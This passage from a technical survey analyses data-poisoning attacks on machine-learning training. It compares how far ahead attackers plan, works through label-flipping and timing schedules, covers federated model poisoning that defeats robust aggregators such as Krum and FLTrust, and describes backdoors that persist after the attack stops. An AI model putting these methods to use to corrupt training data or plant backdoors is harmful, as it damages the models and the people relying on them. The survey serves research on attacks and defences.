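| Batch size | Where the student settles | Long-run cost per step | C below which an opposite target reverses the labels |
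|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The attacker moves the student 1.5 times as far with single examples as with very large batches, and at half the total cost. The reversal is less abrupt in small batches because the student's parameters keep fluctuating around their average.

The attacker gains because it sees each batch before choosing a. The same a moves the student further in batches where the teacher and the target disagree strongly, so the attacker uses a large a on those batches and a small one where the two hardly disagree. Let q be the squared disagreement in a batch, divided by its long-run average. For a slow learner, the one-step rule gives a = (1 − s)q/C, and the push on the student is proportional to aq. The average push therefore depends on the average of q². For normally distributed inputs, this average is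 (P + 2)/P, which is 3 for single examples and 1.2 for batches of ten. At the steady state, the average of aq equals s, and solving for s gives the formula above.

Planning further ahead wouldn't improve this steady state for a slow learner, because the rule that makes a proportional to q already has the lowest perturbation cost of all the rules that produce the same average push. Knowing the future batches would hardly help either, since the student averages over so many that no single batch matters much. This is probably a large part of why the one-step attack comes so close to the clairvoyant one.

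How far the batch-size effect carries over to other settings depends partly on the assumption that the attacker's penalty is Ca² however much the labels in the batch change. If the penalty were based on the actual size of the changes instead, the most useful batches would also be the most heavily penalized. The two effects would cancel, and the student would settle at 1/(1 + C) whatever the batch size. A detector that looks for large label changes would impose this kind of penalty.

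The attacker in this model must also use one value of a for the entire batch. An attacker who could choose a separately for each label, with a total cost equal to the average of the separate costs, could pick out the useful examples within a large batch. At C = 1, the student would then settle at 0.75 for every batch size, so large batches would give no protection.

### Comparison with attacks that plan

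No one has proved that one number can represent the future for nonlinear learners, so the question has to be tested experimentally. Margiotta and colleagues used artificial data to compare four attacks on a linear learner, a perceptron (a single-layer network with a nonlinear output) and a two-layer network. The attacks were the constant attack, the calibrated one-step attack, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the clairvoyant attack.

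The calibrated attack came close to the clairvoyant one, so the learned policy had little room to improve on it. In the linear calculation with single examples and C = 1, the best constant attack has a cost of 0.50 per step, twice that of the calibrated attack. The calibrated attack does better in this case because it reacts to the data, not because it has a longer horizon.

Two features of the problem favor a single weight. First, Margiotta and colleagues judge attacks by their long-run effect, so most of the score comes from the period when the learner is near one state. Even if the learner is nonlinear, a given push near that state has roughly the same lasting effect each time. Second, the target fixes the direction in which each label can change, so the attacker only has to choose the size of the change. The greedy controller that Lessard and colleagues tested also had to choose a direction,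 and no multiplier could correct a bad one.

The clairvoyant and learned attacks were no longer feasible for the image classifiers. A clairvoyant attacker has to optimize every action through all later updates of the learner's parameters, and reinforcement learning requires many simulated training runs. The image experiments did confirm that one-step attacks can make accuracy collapse on real data and that they work especially well with small batches. But the evidence that planning adds little comes from the small learners. Without a planner in the comparison, the image experiments can't show how close a one-step attack comes to the worst possible attack on a deep network.

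Margiotta and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- **Goals.** They study attackers with long-run goals, not attackers who need a result by a certain date.
- **Defences.** The learner applies its update rule and makes no attempt to detect or resist the attack.
- **Data.** The examples in the stream are independent. If consecutive batches resembled each other, an attacker could anticipate useful ones and hold back until they arrived, which a fixed weight does not allow for.
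- **Calibration.** Tuning the weight is slow for complex models, since every value the attacker tries requires a long simulation of the learner.

The calibration problem weakens the practical case for one-step attacks. Each decision takes little compute, but an attacker who lacks the compute to simulate a long training run can't tune the weight that makes those decisions good. The attacker would also have to retune it if the learner's timescale changed. For the linear student, halving the learning rate doubles the correct weight.

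### One-step bounds for a defender

A defender can also use a function of the learner's state to account for the future. Bose and colleagues use such a function to bound the damage from any attacker who reacts to the learner, however far ahead the attacker plans. Like Margiotta and colleagues, they use a long-run average as the score.

Let ℓ(θ) be the damage when the learner's parameters are θ, and let θ′ be the parameters after the next update. Bose and colleagues prove that, for any function λ of the parameters, the average damage is at most the largest value of

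ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over all possible parameters and all data points the attacker may send. The reason is simple. In the steady state, the distribution of the parameters is the same before and after an update, so E[λ(θ′)] and λ(θ) have the same average and cancel. What remains is the average damage, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

The defender only has to examine one update, but the choice of λ determines how useful the bound is. Suppose a mean estimator has η = 0.01 and the damage is the estimate θ. The attacker controls one point in ten, the other points average zero, and all points lie between −1 and 1. The worst attack sends 1 every time and raises the average estimate to 0.1. With λ(θ) = θ, the theorem gives a bound of 0.99, which is nearly useless because the estimate cannot exceed 1. With λ(θ) = 100θ, the terms in θ cancel and the bound is exactly 0.1. The factor of 100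 is 1/η, the same factor the one-step attacker needs against this learner.

Finding a good λ for a complicated learner is about as hard as finding the attacker's value function. Bose and colleagues restrict λ to quadratic functions and obtain computable bounds for mean estimation and linear classifiers, leaving deep networks to future work. Unlike the 2023 analysis, theirs covers learners defended by regularization (a penalty on large parameters) or added noise.

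*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* also gives the attacker a one-step objective. When the attacker poisons a task, it tries to maximize the model's error immediately after that task, measured over all tasks so far. Even against this attacker, on some problems, no defence that limits how far each task can move the model can guarantee that the model converges. This holds when the attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and shifts the average of the data, even by a bounded amount, because the learner can't reliably distinguish the attack from a genuine change in the tasks.

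The label attack on the linear student is a simple example of a frequent attack that shifts the data. At any finite C, the student settles some distance from the teacher and never learns the correct function, even if the attacker looks only one update ahead.

### Attackers with a fixed budget

The future weight matters because the attacker's objective penalizes each alteration, so the attacker has to decide how much to alter. An attacker with a fixed allowance for every round has a different problem. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who can see the learner's gradients and may flip a limited share of the labels in each round of training. The attacker wants to damage the final model as much as possible, but that requires choosing among an enormous number of combinations of flips across all the rounds.

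El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi replace that goal with a one-step objective, in which the attacker flips labels so that the gradient points as far away as possible from the gradient on clean data. They solve this exactly for softmax regression, a standard linear classifier. The attacker calculates how much the best flip of each label would contribute, then flips the labels with the largest contributions until the allowance runs out.

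This rule has no future weight, and multiplying its objective by such a weight would not change the ranking of the labels. Unused flips don't carry over to the next round, so the attacker has no reason to save them. Planning could still help by choosing flips that do less damage now but leave the learner in a worse position afterwards. The proof that the rule is optimal applies to each round separately, not to the sequence of flips over a whole run.

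The one-step rule was still dangerous in the experiments. Flipping 5 per cent of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy substantially or make training unstable, and the chosen flips did more damage than the same number of random ones. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also found that, for a given total number of flips, an attacker can do more damage with access to more of the data than with permission to flip a larger share of the accessible labels. This fits the explanation of the batch-size effect. An attacker who can flip 5 labels can pick the most useful ones when 50 are accessible, but has no choice when only 5 are.

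### Goals with a deadline

A constant future weight is harder to justify if the attacker cares only about the model at a particular time, because the value of a push then depends on how many updates remain. With η/D = 0.01, a push made 300 updates before the deadline retains only 5 per cent of its effect at the end, while one made at the last update retains all of it.

Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, study this kind of problem without an attacker. They look for the training schedule that minimizes a student's error at the end of training. They note that locally optimal schedules, which reduce the error as much as possible at every step, can be much better than constant ones but don't in general give the best final result.

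*Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco, 2024) gives an example. A student that has already mastered one task has a fixed amount of time to learn another. The trainer decides at each moment which task to show it, aiming for the lowest average error on both tasks when the time runs out. Showing only the new task makes the student forget the old one, and alternating between them from the start is better but not optimal. In the best schedule, the trainer shows only the new task until the errors on the two tasks are roughly equal, then brings back the old one.

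Mori and colleagues could calculate this schedule because, when inputs have very many features, a few summary quantities describe how their two-layer student behaves. These quantities include the overlaps between the student's parameters and the teachers', and they follow deterministic equations even though the individual examples are random. The calculation solves these equations forwards from the start, solves a second set backwards from the deadline, adjusts the schedule, and repeats until the schedule stops changing. The method relies on Pontryagin's principle, which is a necessary condition for optimality but not generally a sufficient one, so the result is only a candidate for the best schedule.

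The trainer can get most of the benefit without the full plan. Mori and colleagues tested a simpler rule that shows only the new task until the two errors are equal and then mixes the tasks at random. In the model, this rule did about as well as the calculated schedule, and it gave the best overall results on a dataset of clothing images. The trainer only has to estimate the two current errors to apply it, but Mori and colleagues found the rule by first solving the long-horizon problem.

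## The case for a partial horizon or a learned policy

An attacker can also plan several steps ahead without planning for the whole future. Zhang and colleagues describe a spectrum of attacks between the greedy one and full planning, in which better results require more computation. An attacker with limited computing power can add steps to the plan until the improvement from another step no longer justifies the extra computation.

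The single cluster center from the earlier example, which the attacker wants to move from 2 to 3, shows how fast the gains shrink. With the same costs as before, and again ignoring random scatter, a receding-horizon attack gives these results:

| Horizon h | First alteration | Where the center settles | Total discounted cost | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 0.10 | 1.18 | 2,105 | 14% |
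| 5 | 0.49 | 1.65 | 1,506 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 1,140 | 73% |
| 20 | 1.64 | 2.27 | 853 | 90% |
| 40 | 2.43 | 2.51 | 722 | 98% |
| 80 | 2.89 | 2.64 | 697 | 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 2.99 | 2.67 | 696 | 100% |

The first nine extra steps gain 59 percentage points, and the last 40 gain less than two. At h = 20 the attacker alters the first point only about half as much as the best plan would, but still gets 90 per cent of the saving. This is because the loss grows with the square of the shortfall, so a moderate shortfall causes only a small loss.

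A 20-step horizon did less well in Zhang and colleagues' logistic-regression tests. In several of them, the far-sighted attacks incurred higher costs than no attack for about the first 50 rounds, and only then began to make up the difference. With h = 20, the planner's horizon ends before that recovery begins. How many steps are enough therefore depends on how long the early costs take to recover, which the attacker may not know before trying a longer horizon.

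### What each step of foresight costs

Pannek and Worthmann (2011) point out in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* that the length of the horizon largely determines how much computing a receding-horizon controller needs. With d features per data point, a plan of h steps contains h × d unknowns. Many solvers also treat the learner's parameters after each update as unknowns, which adds another h × p for a learner with p parameters.

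On each pass, the solver simulates h updates, works out how the total cost responds to every alteration, and improves the plan. Wang and Chaudhuri show how to do the middle part efficiently. The effect of a point on the final model is a product of one matrix for each later update, and neighboring points share most of that product. By working backwards from the end, the attacker can reuse it, and gets the gradients for all T points of a stream in time proportional to Td², where d is also the number of parameters. Computing each one from scratch would take time proportional to T²d². (For logistic regression the matrices are so simple that the attacker could reduce the time to Td.)

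A solver that uses second derivatives needs fewer passes, but has to solve a system of linear equations on each one. Each update depends only on the previous one. If the solver ignores this structure, the time per pass grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so going from 20 steps to 80 makes a pass 64 times as slow. If it uses the structure, the same increase makes a pass four times as slow, but doubling both the features and the parameters still makes it about eight times as slow. This rules out these solvers for neural networks, and tracing gradients through many updates also takes a lot of memory.

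The attacker has to repeat this calculation at every decision because the real data differ from those in the plan. Exact dynamic programming would avoid the repetition by computing the optimal value function V once for every state, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If the attacker divides the range of each parameter into 100 values and stores the expected future cost for each combination, one cluster center needs 100 entries, two need 10,000, and a classifier with 30 parameters needs 10⁶⁰. Linear problems with quadratic costs, like Chen and Zhu's first experiment, are an exception.

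To compare how much computation these approaches need, suppose the learner has 30 features and the attack consists of 300 decisions. Assume also that the solver makes 50 passes over each plan, or 10 if it starts from a good guess, and that an attacker can train a policy in 100 practice runs of 1,000 updates each.

| Attack | Unknowns per plan | Plans to solve | Simulated learner updates |
|---|---|---|---|
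| One step ahead | 30 | 300 | 15,000 |
| h = 20 | 600 | 300 | 300,000 |
| h = 80 | 2,400 | 300 | 1,200,000 |
| h = 80, starting from the last plan | 2,400 | 300 | about 240,000 |
| h = 80, replanning every ten steps | 2,400 | 30 | 120,000 |
| Learned policy | None | None | 100,000, all before the attack |

These counts leave out the solver's linear algebra and the training of the policy's neural networks, which can be considerable. On Zhang and colleagues' 12-core desktop, training a policy took 24 hours, which left the planner at most 288 seconds on average for each of its 300 decisions. At that rate, the planner would need ten days for an attack of 3,000 decisions, while the policy would still need one day plus a trivial time per decision. A planner that needs 288 seconds per decision can't keep up with a learner that updates every minute.

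### Making a short plan go further

An attacker who plans only a few steps ahead can add an estimate of the cost remaining after the plan ends. An easy estimate is the cost of continuing some simple attack forever, or of stopping the attack. In the cluster example, an attacker who looks one step ahead and adds the cost of never attacking again ends up with a total cost of 1,209, which is 69 per cent of the possible saving, against 14 per cent for the plain greedy attack. With ten steps, the same estimate raises the share from 73 to 84 per cent.

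The estimate also makes the one-step attacker overshoot. Its first alteration is 6.5, more than twice the best one, and the center settles at 3.30, beyond the target. At every step the attacker plans as if the clean data will pull the center back unopposed, but then it attacks again at the next step.

Training a policy also yields an estimate of this kind. Zhang and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning method that trains two networks, one to choose alterations and one to predict the total cost of each choice. An attacker could plan a few steps ahead and use the second network to estimate the cost after that. Planning those steps could correct some of the network's errors.

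An attacker can also save computation by planning in blocks, carrying out ten steps of each plan before making a new one. This weakens the attack only a little when the learner is slow and nearly linear. If the clean points have a standard deviation of 1, chance moves the cluster center by only about 0.03 over ten updates, so the old plan remains almost right. Planning in blocks would do much more harm to the label attack that Margiotta and colleagues studied, where reacting to each example can halve the attacker's cost.

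The attacker can also plan in larger time steps. Using the same alteration for ten consecutive steps reduces a plan of 80 steps with 30 features from 2,400 unknowns to 240. Treating ten small updates as one large one also shortens the simulation, with little error if the learner is slow. Ten updates at a rate of 0.01 leave 90.4 per cent of a displacement, compared with 90 per cent after one update at 0.1.

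Reusing the last plan has no downside in principle. After one step, 79 of the 80 planned alterations remain, so the solver can start from those and add a guess for the new final one. This works best if the attacker keeps the same randomly sampled future points from one plan to the next, because drawing new ones makes the old plan a worse starting guess.

### What control theory guarantees

Control theorists have studied for decades how much a controller loses by planning only h steps ahead. *Error bounds for rolling horizon policies in discrete-time Markov control processes* (Hernandez-Lerma and Lasserre, 1990) gives conditions under which the controller's performance approaches the optimum geometrically as h grows, from any starting state. The bounds cover performance measured as a discounted total or as a long-run average.

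Suppose that costs are discounted, that each step's cost is between 0 and C, and that the attacker solves every h-step problem exactly, including the expectation over future data.

1. Lengthening a plan from h − 1 steps to h adds at most γʰ⁻¹C to its cost, because the extra step lies h − 1 steps ahead.
2. By replanning, the attacker adds one such step to the plan at every later decision.
3. The discounted sum of these additions is at most γʰ · C/(1 − γ), so the attacker loses no more than this compared with the best policy.

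Since C/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total, the guaranteed loss is a fraction γʰ of that total. With γ = 0.99 and h = 80, the fraction is 45 per cent. The attacker would need 459 steps to bring it down to 1 per cent.

In the cluster example, a step without any alteration adds at most 40 to the attacker's objective, so the bound at h = 80 is 0.45 × 4,000, or about 1,790. The actual loss is about 1. The bound is so loose because it accounts only for discounting. The clean data also gradually undo each push, and the attacker can correct later for what an earlier plan left out. Together, these effects reduce the loss by about 8 per cent for each step added to a long plan, compared with 1 per cent from discounting alone.

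*Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* gives a bound that accounts for some of this. The bound uses a Doeblin coefficient, which measures how much the present state and action determine the next state and works like a second discount factor. If the next state depends mostly on chance, even a short horizon is nearly optimal. The coefficient doesn't help when the learner is deterministic, because two different alterations generally produce two different sets of parameters with certainty. The coefficient then takes its worst value, even if the two sets are almost identical.

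Grüne and Rantzer (2007), in *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers*, drop discounting and compare the total cost still to come with the cost of the present step. If the total is never more than β + 1 times the present cost, planning N steps costs at most this fraction more than the optimum:

βᴺ / ((β + 1)ᴺ⁻² − βᴺ)

The bound applies once the denominator is positive. In their example, the state doubles at every step unless the controller acts, and each step costs the square of the state plus the square of the action. They find β = 8/3, which guarantees a loss below 50 per cent with a planning horizon of 12 steps, below 10 per cent with 16 and below 1 per cent with 23. They don't claim these figures are tight, and a direct calculation shows that much shorter horizons are enough. Planning three steps ahead loses 2.3 per cent, and planning four ahead loses 0.05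 per cent. With a two-step horizon, however, the controller only holds the state where it is, and the cost grows without limit.

Poisoning fits this condition badly because the attacker usually has to keep incurring costs to hold the learner near the target. Once the cluster center has settled, the discounted cost still to come is 100 times the cost of the present step, so β is at least 99 and the formula does not apply to horizons shorter than 917 steps. Yet forty steps are enough to achieve 98 per cent of the possible cost reduction.

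A later result, from Grüne's (2013) *Economic receding horizon control without terminal constraints*, suits such attacks better because it covers controllers whose best steady state has a continuing cost. It relies on a turnpike property, which means that good plans of any length spend most of their time near the best steady state, much as drivers on long journeys between different towns use the same motorway. If the controller can also move the system easily enough, the truncated plan is nearly optimal and brings the system close to that state. In the table for the cluster center, the resting point likewise approaches 2.67 as h grows.

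Adding an estimate of future cost at the end of the plan can give a stronger guarantee. Grüne and Rantzer show that if the estimate is the cost of a strategy the controller could carry out, the loss is at most the largest amount by which the estimate exceeds the true optimal cost. Discounting shrinks this bound by a further factor of γʰ. The attack is also never worse than the simple attack used to form the estimate, which is why the one-step attacker who overshot the target still did better than no attack. An arbitrary estimate has no such guarantee, and Grüne and Rantzer mention a negative result for linear systems in which performance does not improve steadily with the horizon.

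*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) gives a guarantee for a controller that resembles the calibrated one-step attack. The controller multiplies part of the planned cost by a factor λ, and if λ is large enough, its total cost is at most λ times the optimum. A longer horizon tightens the bound. Hansson and Wahlberg (2026), in *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, weight each mistake by how often the system visits the state where it occurs. This is promising for poisoning because an attacked learner visits only a tiny part of its possible states, and a value estimate needs to be accurate only there. Their bound covers processes that end, such as an attack that stops once it reaches its target.

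All these guarantees assume that the controller finds the best plan each time. A local solver may not find it, and for most learners an attacker can't check whether it has.

### Schedules that contain a plan

An attacker who may change only K points has to decide which ones. With 40 changes in a stream of 400 points, there are about 10⁵⁵ possible choices. Wang and Chaudhuri tested three ways to avoid searching through all of them on linear classifiers, assuming the attacker knows the complete stream.

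- **The incremental attack** is the one they call greedy, which always picks the point with the largest gradient. It needs many rounds and can get stuck in a local optimum.
- **The interval attack** changes K consecutive points. It tries different starting positions, optimizes the points in each interval and keeps the best result.
- **The teach-and-reinforce attack** spends a fraction α of the changes on the very first points and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining stream. For 40 changes and α = 0.5, it changes the first 20 points and then every 19th. The attacker tries four values of α: 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

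All three attacks still trace each alteration through the later updates and simplify only the timing. The interval attack may require several hundred optimizations for a stream of 400 points, while teach-and-reinforce requires four.

The experiments used handwritten digits, clothing images, spam data and an artificial mixture of two groups of points. Each classifier started from parameters trained on clean data and was more than 90 per cent accurate without an attack. Wang and Chaudhuri also varied the learning rate, which was constant, inversely proportional to the square root of time ("slow decay") or inversely proportional to time ("fast decay").

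The incremental and interval attacks did best overall when only the final classifier mattered, and teach-and-reinforce did best when the damage counted at every step. Teach-and-reinforce has the same shape as the plans Zhang and colleagues' solver found, but a person designed it in advance.

The best positions followed the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Only the final model counts | Every model counts |
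|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of the stream | Start, sometimes spread out |
| Slow decay | End of the stream | Start, sometimes spread out |
| Fast decay | Start | Start |

With fast decay, the learner's step size for the first point of a 400-point stream is 400 times that for the last, so early changes have the most influence even after hundreds of later updates have weakened them. With a constant rate, every point gets the same step size, so the latest points have the most influence because fewer updates follow them. Slow decay could have favored either early or late points, since the first step is 20 times the last, but the weakening from later updates evidently outweighed the larger early steps. The attacks were most effective against fast decay.

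On the three real datasets, the best of the attacks beat an attacker who ignored the order of the data and one who flipped labels. Wang and Chaudhuri could not compute the best possible choice of positions, so their results don't show how much worse a schedule does than a full search. The results do suggest that an attacker can pick a good schedule based on the learner's learning rate and whether the intermediate models matter.

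### Learning the policy before the attack

Most experiments with learned attack policies since 2022 concern federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the devices, and each device returns an update computed on its own data. The server combines the updates, often with a robust rule that limits the influence of unusual ones. An attacker who controls some devices can send any update from them, which researchers call model poisoning. This gives the attacker more freedom than altering data does, but the planning problem is the same.

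Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, trained a policy for an attacker who wants to make the model as inaccurate as possible. The attacker knows the server's rules but not the other devices' data, so it estimates what those data look like from changes in the shared model. It then builds a simulator of the whole system and trains the policy there by reinforcement learning. The reward in each round is the increase in the model's error. These increases add up to the total change in error, so the reward trains the policy to increase the final model's error.

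A full update has one component for each model parameter, too many for the policy to choose directly. Li, Sun and Zheng therefore let it choose two or three settings of a simple search, such as how many steps to take and how far to scale the result. The policy's only inputs are the model's last hidden layer and how many of the attacker's devices the server has picked.

The main experiment had 100 devices, 20 of them controlled by the attacker, and ran for 1,000 rounds with ten devices in each. The learned policy began attacking in round 100, and the other attacks began in round 0. Against Krum, a rule that selects an update lying close to its neighbors, the learned policy reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to about 10 per cent, no better than guessing. Against a median-based rule that also limits the size of updates, accuracy fell to around 50 per cent on average. One-round attacks also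 caused sharp drops when the server picked several malicious devices, but the model soon recovered. The learned policy kept accuracy low, even though it couldn't see the honest devices' updates and two of the other attacks could.

A smaller experiment on artificial data, again against Krum, shows when the advantage is largest. The figures are the model's accuracy under attack:

| Attack | 5% of devices | 10% of devices | 20% of devices |
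|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.70% | 99.02% | 99.86% |
| Inner product manipulation | 99.66% | 88.88% | 68.96% |
| Explicit boosting | 99.68% | 84.26% | 70.06% |
| Local model poisoning | 99.68% | 89.38% | 69.04% |
| Learned policy | 68.90% | 68.90% | 68.90% |

The repeated 68.90 is probably the accuracy of a model that gives every point the same label, so no attack could easily do more damage. The one-round attacks also lower accuracy to 68.90 when the attacker controls a fifth of the devices. They do no damage when it controls only a twentieth, but the learned policy does as much as it did with a fifth.

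Li, Sun and Zheng attribute their attack's success mainly to its long-term goal. They may be right, but they didn't test the same policy with a one-round goal. Their attack also constructs updates differently from the others and, unlike them, is trained against a simulation of the server's actual rule. Either difference could explain part of its advantage.

One step of their proof leaves out a term, which makes long planning look unnecessary. According to that step, the difference between two shared models shrinks in every round to at most the honest devices' share of its previous size, here 80 per cent. Only about 1 per cent of any push would then remain after 20 rounds. But if the learning rate were zero, the model would never change and the difference would not shrink at all. With the term restored and a small learning rate, the difference shrinks only slightly per round, and pushes can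 last for a long time.

#### The price of a cheap policy

Restricting the policy to a few settings makes training feasible for large networks but can severely weaken the attack. On the artificial data, the model had only 28 parameters, so Li, Sun and Zheng could also train a policy that chose the full update. Against the median-based rule, that policy reduced accuracy to 68.90 per cent. The policy with two settings reduced it only to 88.04 per cent, slightly below the 89.04 per cent after a one-round attack. Against FLTrust, a rule that compares each update with one the server computes on its own trusted data, the policy with two settings did no damage, while the full policy again reduced accuracy to 68.90 per cent. Results for large networks, where only the restricted version is feasible, may therefore understate what a learned attack could do with more computing.

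The policy also takes a lot of computing in total. Training took up to eight of the 20 hours that the simulated system needed for its 1,000 rounds. During the attack, the policy needed 5.8 seconds per round on handwritten digits, because it still had to run its simple search. Local model poisoning, which solves a new optimization problem every round, needed 7.7 seconds. At 1.9 seconds saved per round, the policy would need about 15,000 rounds to make up for eight hours of training. The extra computing did give Li, Sun and Zheng a stronger attack.

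For a larger network trained on color photographs, the policy took 6 seconds per round and the optimizer took 30, but training the policy took about 20 hours. At 72 seconds per round, the system under attack would have finished its own training by then, so an attacker would need faster hardware or would have to train the policy in advance. A planner would be no easier to run in real time. One simulated round took about 0.05 seconds on the smaller networks, so in the 72 seconds between rounds the attacker could simulate about 1,440 rounds, or 18 futures of 80 rounds each. By comparison, the policy trained on 40,000 to 80,000 simulated rounds.

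#### Backdoors that last

*Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing horizons. Its attacker wants the model to misclassify inputs that carry a chosen pattern and to work normally otherwise. The policy again only tunes the settings of a hand-made method. Anticipate, one of the rival attacks, plans a few rounds ahead by simulating how the server and other devices will respond.

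Each attack ran for 100 rounds against a server that simply averaged the updates, and during that time the backdoor worked almost every time. At round 300, 200 rounds after the attacks had stopped, it still worked 80 per cent of the time under the learned attack, but less than 40 per cent under the others, including Anticipate. A test that ended at round 100 would have missed this difference. Anticipate correctly assumes that the server averages updates, so a wrong model of the server can't explain its faster decline. Its shorter horizon is a plausible reason, but the two attacks also build their updates in different ways.

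*A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-learning to train an attack policy to adapt quickly to new situations. If this works well, the initial training would serve many attacks. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses meta-learning to train a defense policy, with learned attacks as the simulated opponents.

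Control theory also offers feedback rules that need neither a long plan nor a trained policy. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses sliding mode control, in which the designer chooses a path towards the goal and the controller pushes the system back whenever it strays. The attacker uses this to bring the model to a chosen accuracy, such as 30 per cent. Even without a long horizon, the attack took about 60 minutes to converge on one image task, while four simpler attacks took 38 to 56 minutes.

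## When one step of foresight fails: strength, direction and timing

An attacker who looks only one update ahead can push the learner too weakly or too hard, in the wrong direction, or at the wrong time. Putting a larger weight on the next step's target cost corrects the strength of the push but does little for its direction or timing. To correct those, the attacker needs a different measure of progress or has to plan several steps ahead.

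### Strength

The smallest example has a single number x for the learner's position, with 0 for the state it reaches on clean data and 1 for the attacker's target. At each step the attacker chooses a push a, and then

x′ = 0.98x + 0.02a

cost = ½a² + ½(1 − x′)²

This example uses a linear student with very large batches, no randomness and no discounting. The learning rate and attack cost are the ones Margiotta and colleagues used in most of their simulations of linear students.

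Write e = 1 − x′ for the distance left after the update. An attacker who plans h steps ahead chooses the first push to minimize

½a² + ½Pₕe² + Qₕe

The last two terms cover the next position and everything after it in the plan, apart from a constant. A one-step plan has P₁ = 1 and Q₁ = 0. Working backwards from the end of the plan, each added step changes the two numbers as follows:

Pₕ₊₁ = 1 + 0.9604Pₕ / (1 + 0.0004Pₕ)

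Qₕ₊₁ = 0.98(Qₕ + 0.02Pₕ) / (1 + 0.0004Pₕ)

The best push is a = 0.02(Pₕe + Qₕ). Once the learner has settled, x equals a, so it rests at

x = 0.02(Pₕ + Qₕ) / (1 + 0.02Pₕ)

| Attack | P | Q | First push from x = 0 | Resting point | Share of the possible long-run saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 8% |
| h = 10 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 52% |
| h = 20 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 76% |
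| h = 50 | 19.6 | 8.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 96% |
| h = 100 | 20.9 | 12.8 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 99.8% |
| Unlimited | 21.0 | 14.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 100% |
| One step, future weight 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 100% |

All the receding-horizon attackers push in the right direction but too weakly, and they need to plan about a hundred steps ahead to get close to the best resting point. An attacker that plans only one step ahead, with a weight of 50, reaches that point exactly.

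P grows quickly with the horizon, reaching 93 per cent of its final value at h = 50, when Q has reached only 57 per cent. Q exists because the clean data keep pulling the learner back, so some distance to the target will remain later whatever the attacker does now. A push now also reduces that later distance, but a short plan ends before most of this benefit arrives.

P and Q also explain why the calibrated attacker pushes too hard at first. The attacker with weight 50 values a small move towards the target at 50e, while the true value is 21.0e + 14.5. These are equal when e is 0.5, where the learner settles. At the start, e is close to 1, so the attacker values the move at about 50 when its true value is about 35.5. If the learner started closer to the target than this resting point, the attacker would push too weakly instead.

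The mistake adds only 0.5 to the weighted attacker's total. On the way from x = 0, that attacker accumulates 15.25 above the steady level of 0.25 per step, compared with 14.75 under the optimal plan. An attacker who used both numbers, 21.0 and 14.5, would do as well as the optimal plan while simulating only one update.

Margiotta and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared the calibrated and clairvoyant attacks on the same stream of single examples. The calibrated attacker's actions were usually somewhat larger, except when the clairvoyant attacker acted very strongly. They attribute this to the clairvoyant attacker's ability to act more strongly when it knows the effort will be worthwhile. The two attacks still moved the student along almost identical paths.

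The right weight depends on the attacker's goal as well as the learner. If the attacker discounts by a factor of 0.995 per step, as in Margiotta and colleagues' experiments, a lasting push is worth about 40 times its first effect, and the best plan settles at 0.45. Their formula gives 50 because they assume the steady state dominates the total cost.

How well one step of foresight works also depends on how much of the data the attacker controls. Margiotta and colleagues analyze an attacker that can alter only a fraction ρ of each batch but calculates as if it controlled the whole batch. With large batches, the student settles at 1/(C/ρ + 1), where C is the cost of acting. For C = 1 and ρ = 0.5 this is one third, but the best resting point is 0.2, so the attacker pushes too hard and gets only 56 per cent of the possible saving. Halving the future weight would fix this, and an attacker that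 tuned the weight in a simulation that included the clean data would find that out.

### Direction

The learner now has two parameters whose displacements decay at different rates. The slow one behaves as before. The fast one loses half of any displacement at each update, so its rule is x′ = 0.5x + 0.5a. The attacker can push each parameter separately, with the same penalty as before, and wants both at 1. The best resting point is again 0.5 for each.

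| Attack | Fast parameter rests at | Slow parameter rests at | Share of the possible long-run saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.33 | 0.02 | 48% |
| One step, weight 3 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 59% |
| One step, weight 50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 57% |
| 20 steps, no extra weight | 0.50 | 0.25 | 88% |
| One step, weights 2 and 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |

The best single weights, about 3 and about 33, both reach only 59 per cent. With a low weight, the attacker neglects the slow parameter, and with a high one it wastes effort on the fast parameter, whose displacement will soon be gone. An attacker that plans 20 steps ahead does much better, even though it still pushes the slow parameter only half as far as it should. A one-step attacker with a separate weight for each parameter does better still.

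Ordinary gradient descent produces this mixture of speeds whenever some features vary more than others. In the general form of Margiotta and colleagues' result, the right weight is D/(σ²η), where σ² is the variance of the features. A feature with five times the standard deviation of another would need a weight 25 times smaller, which is the ratio between 50 and 2 in the example.

Their experiments mostly avoid the problem because the attacker can't choose a direction. In the logistic-regression test on handwritten digits, they also reduced the images to ten uncorrelated components with equal variance, so the learner picks up all ten at about the same speed. A dataset with strongly correlated features would have fast and slow directions even if each feature had the same variance.

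#### When the objective has no price in it

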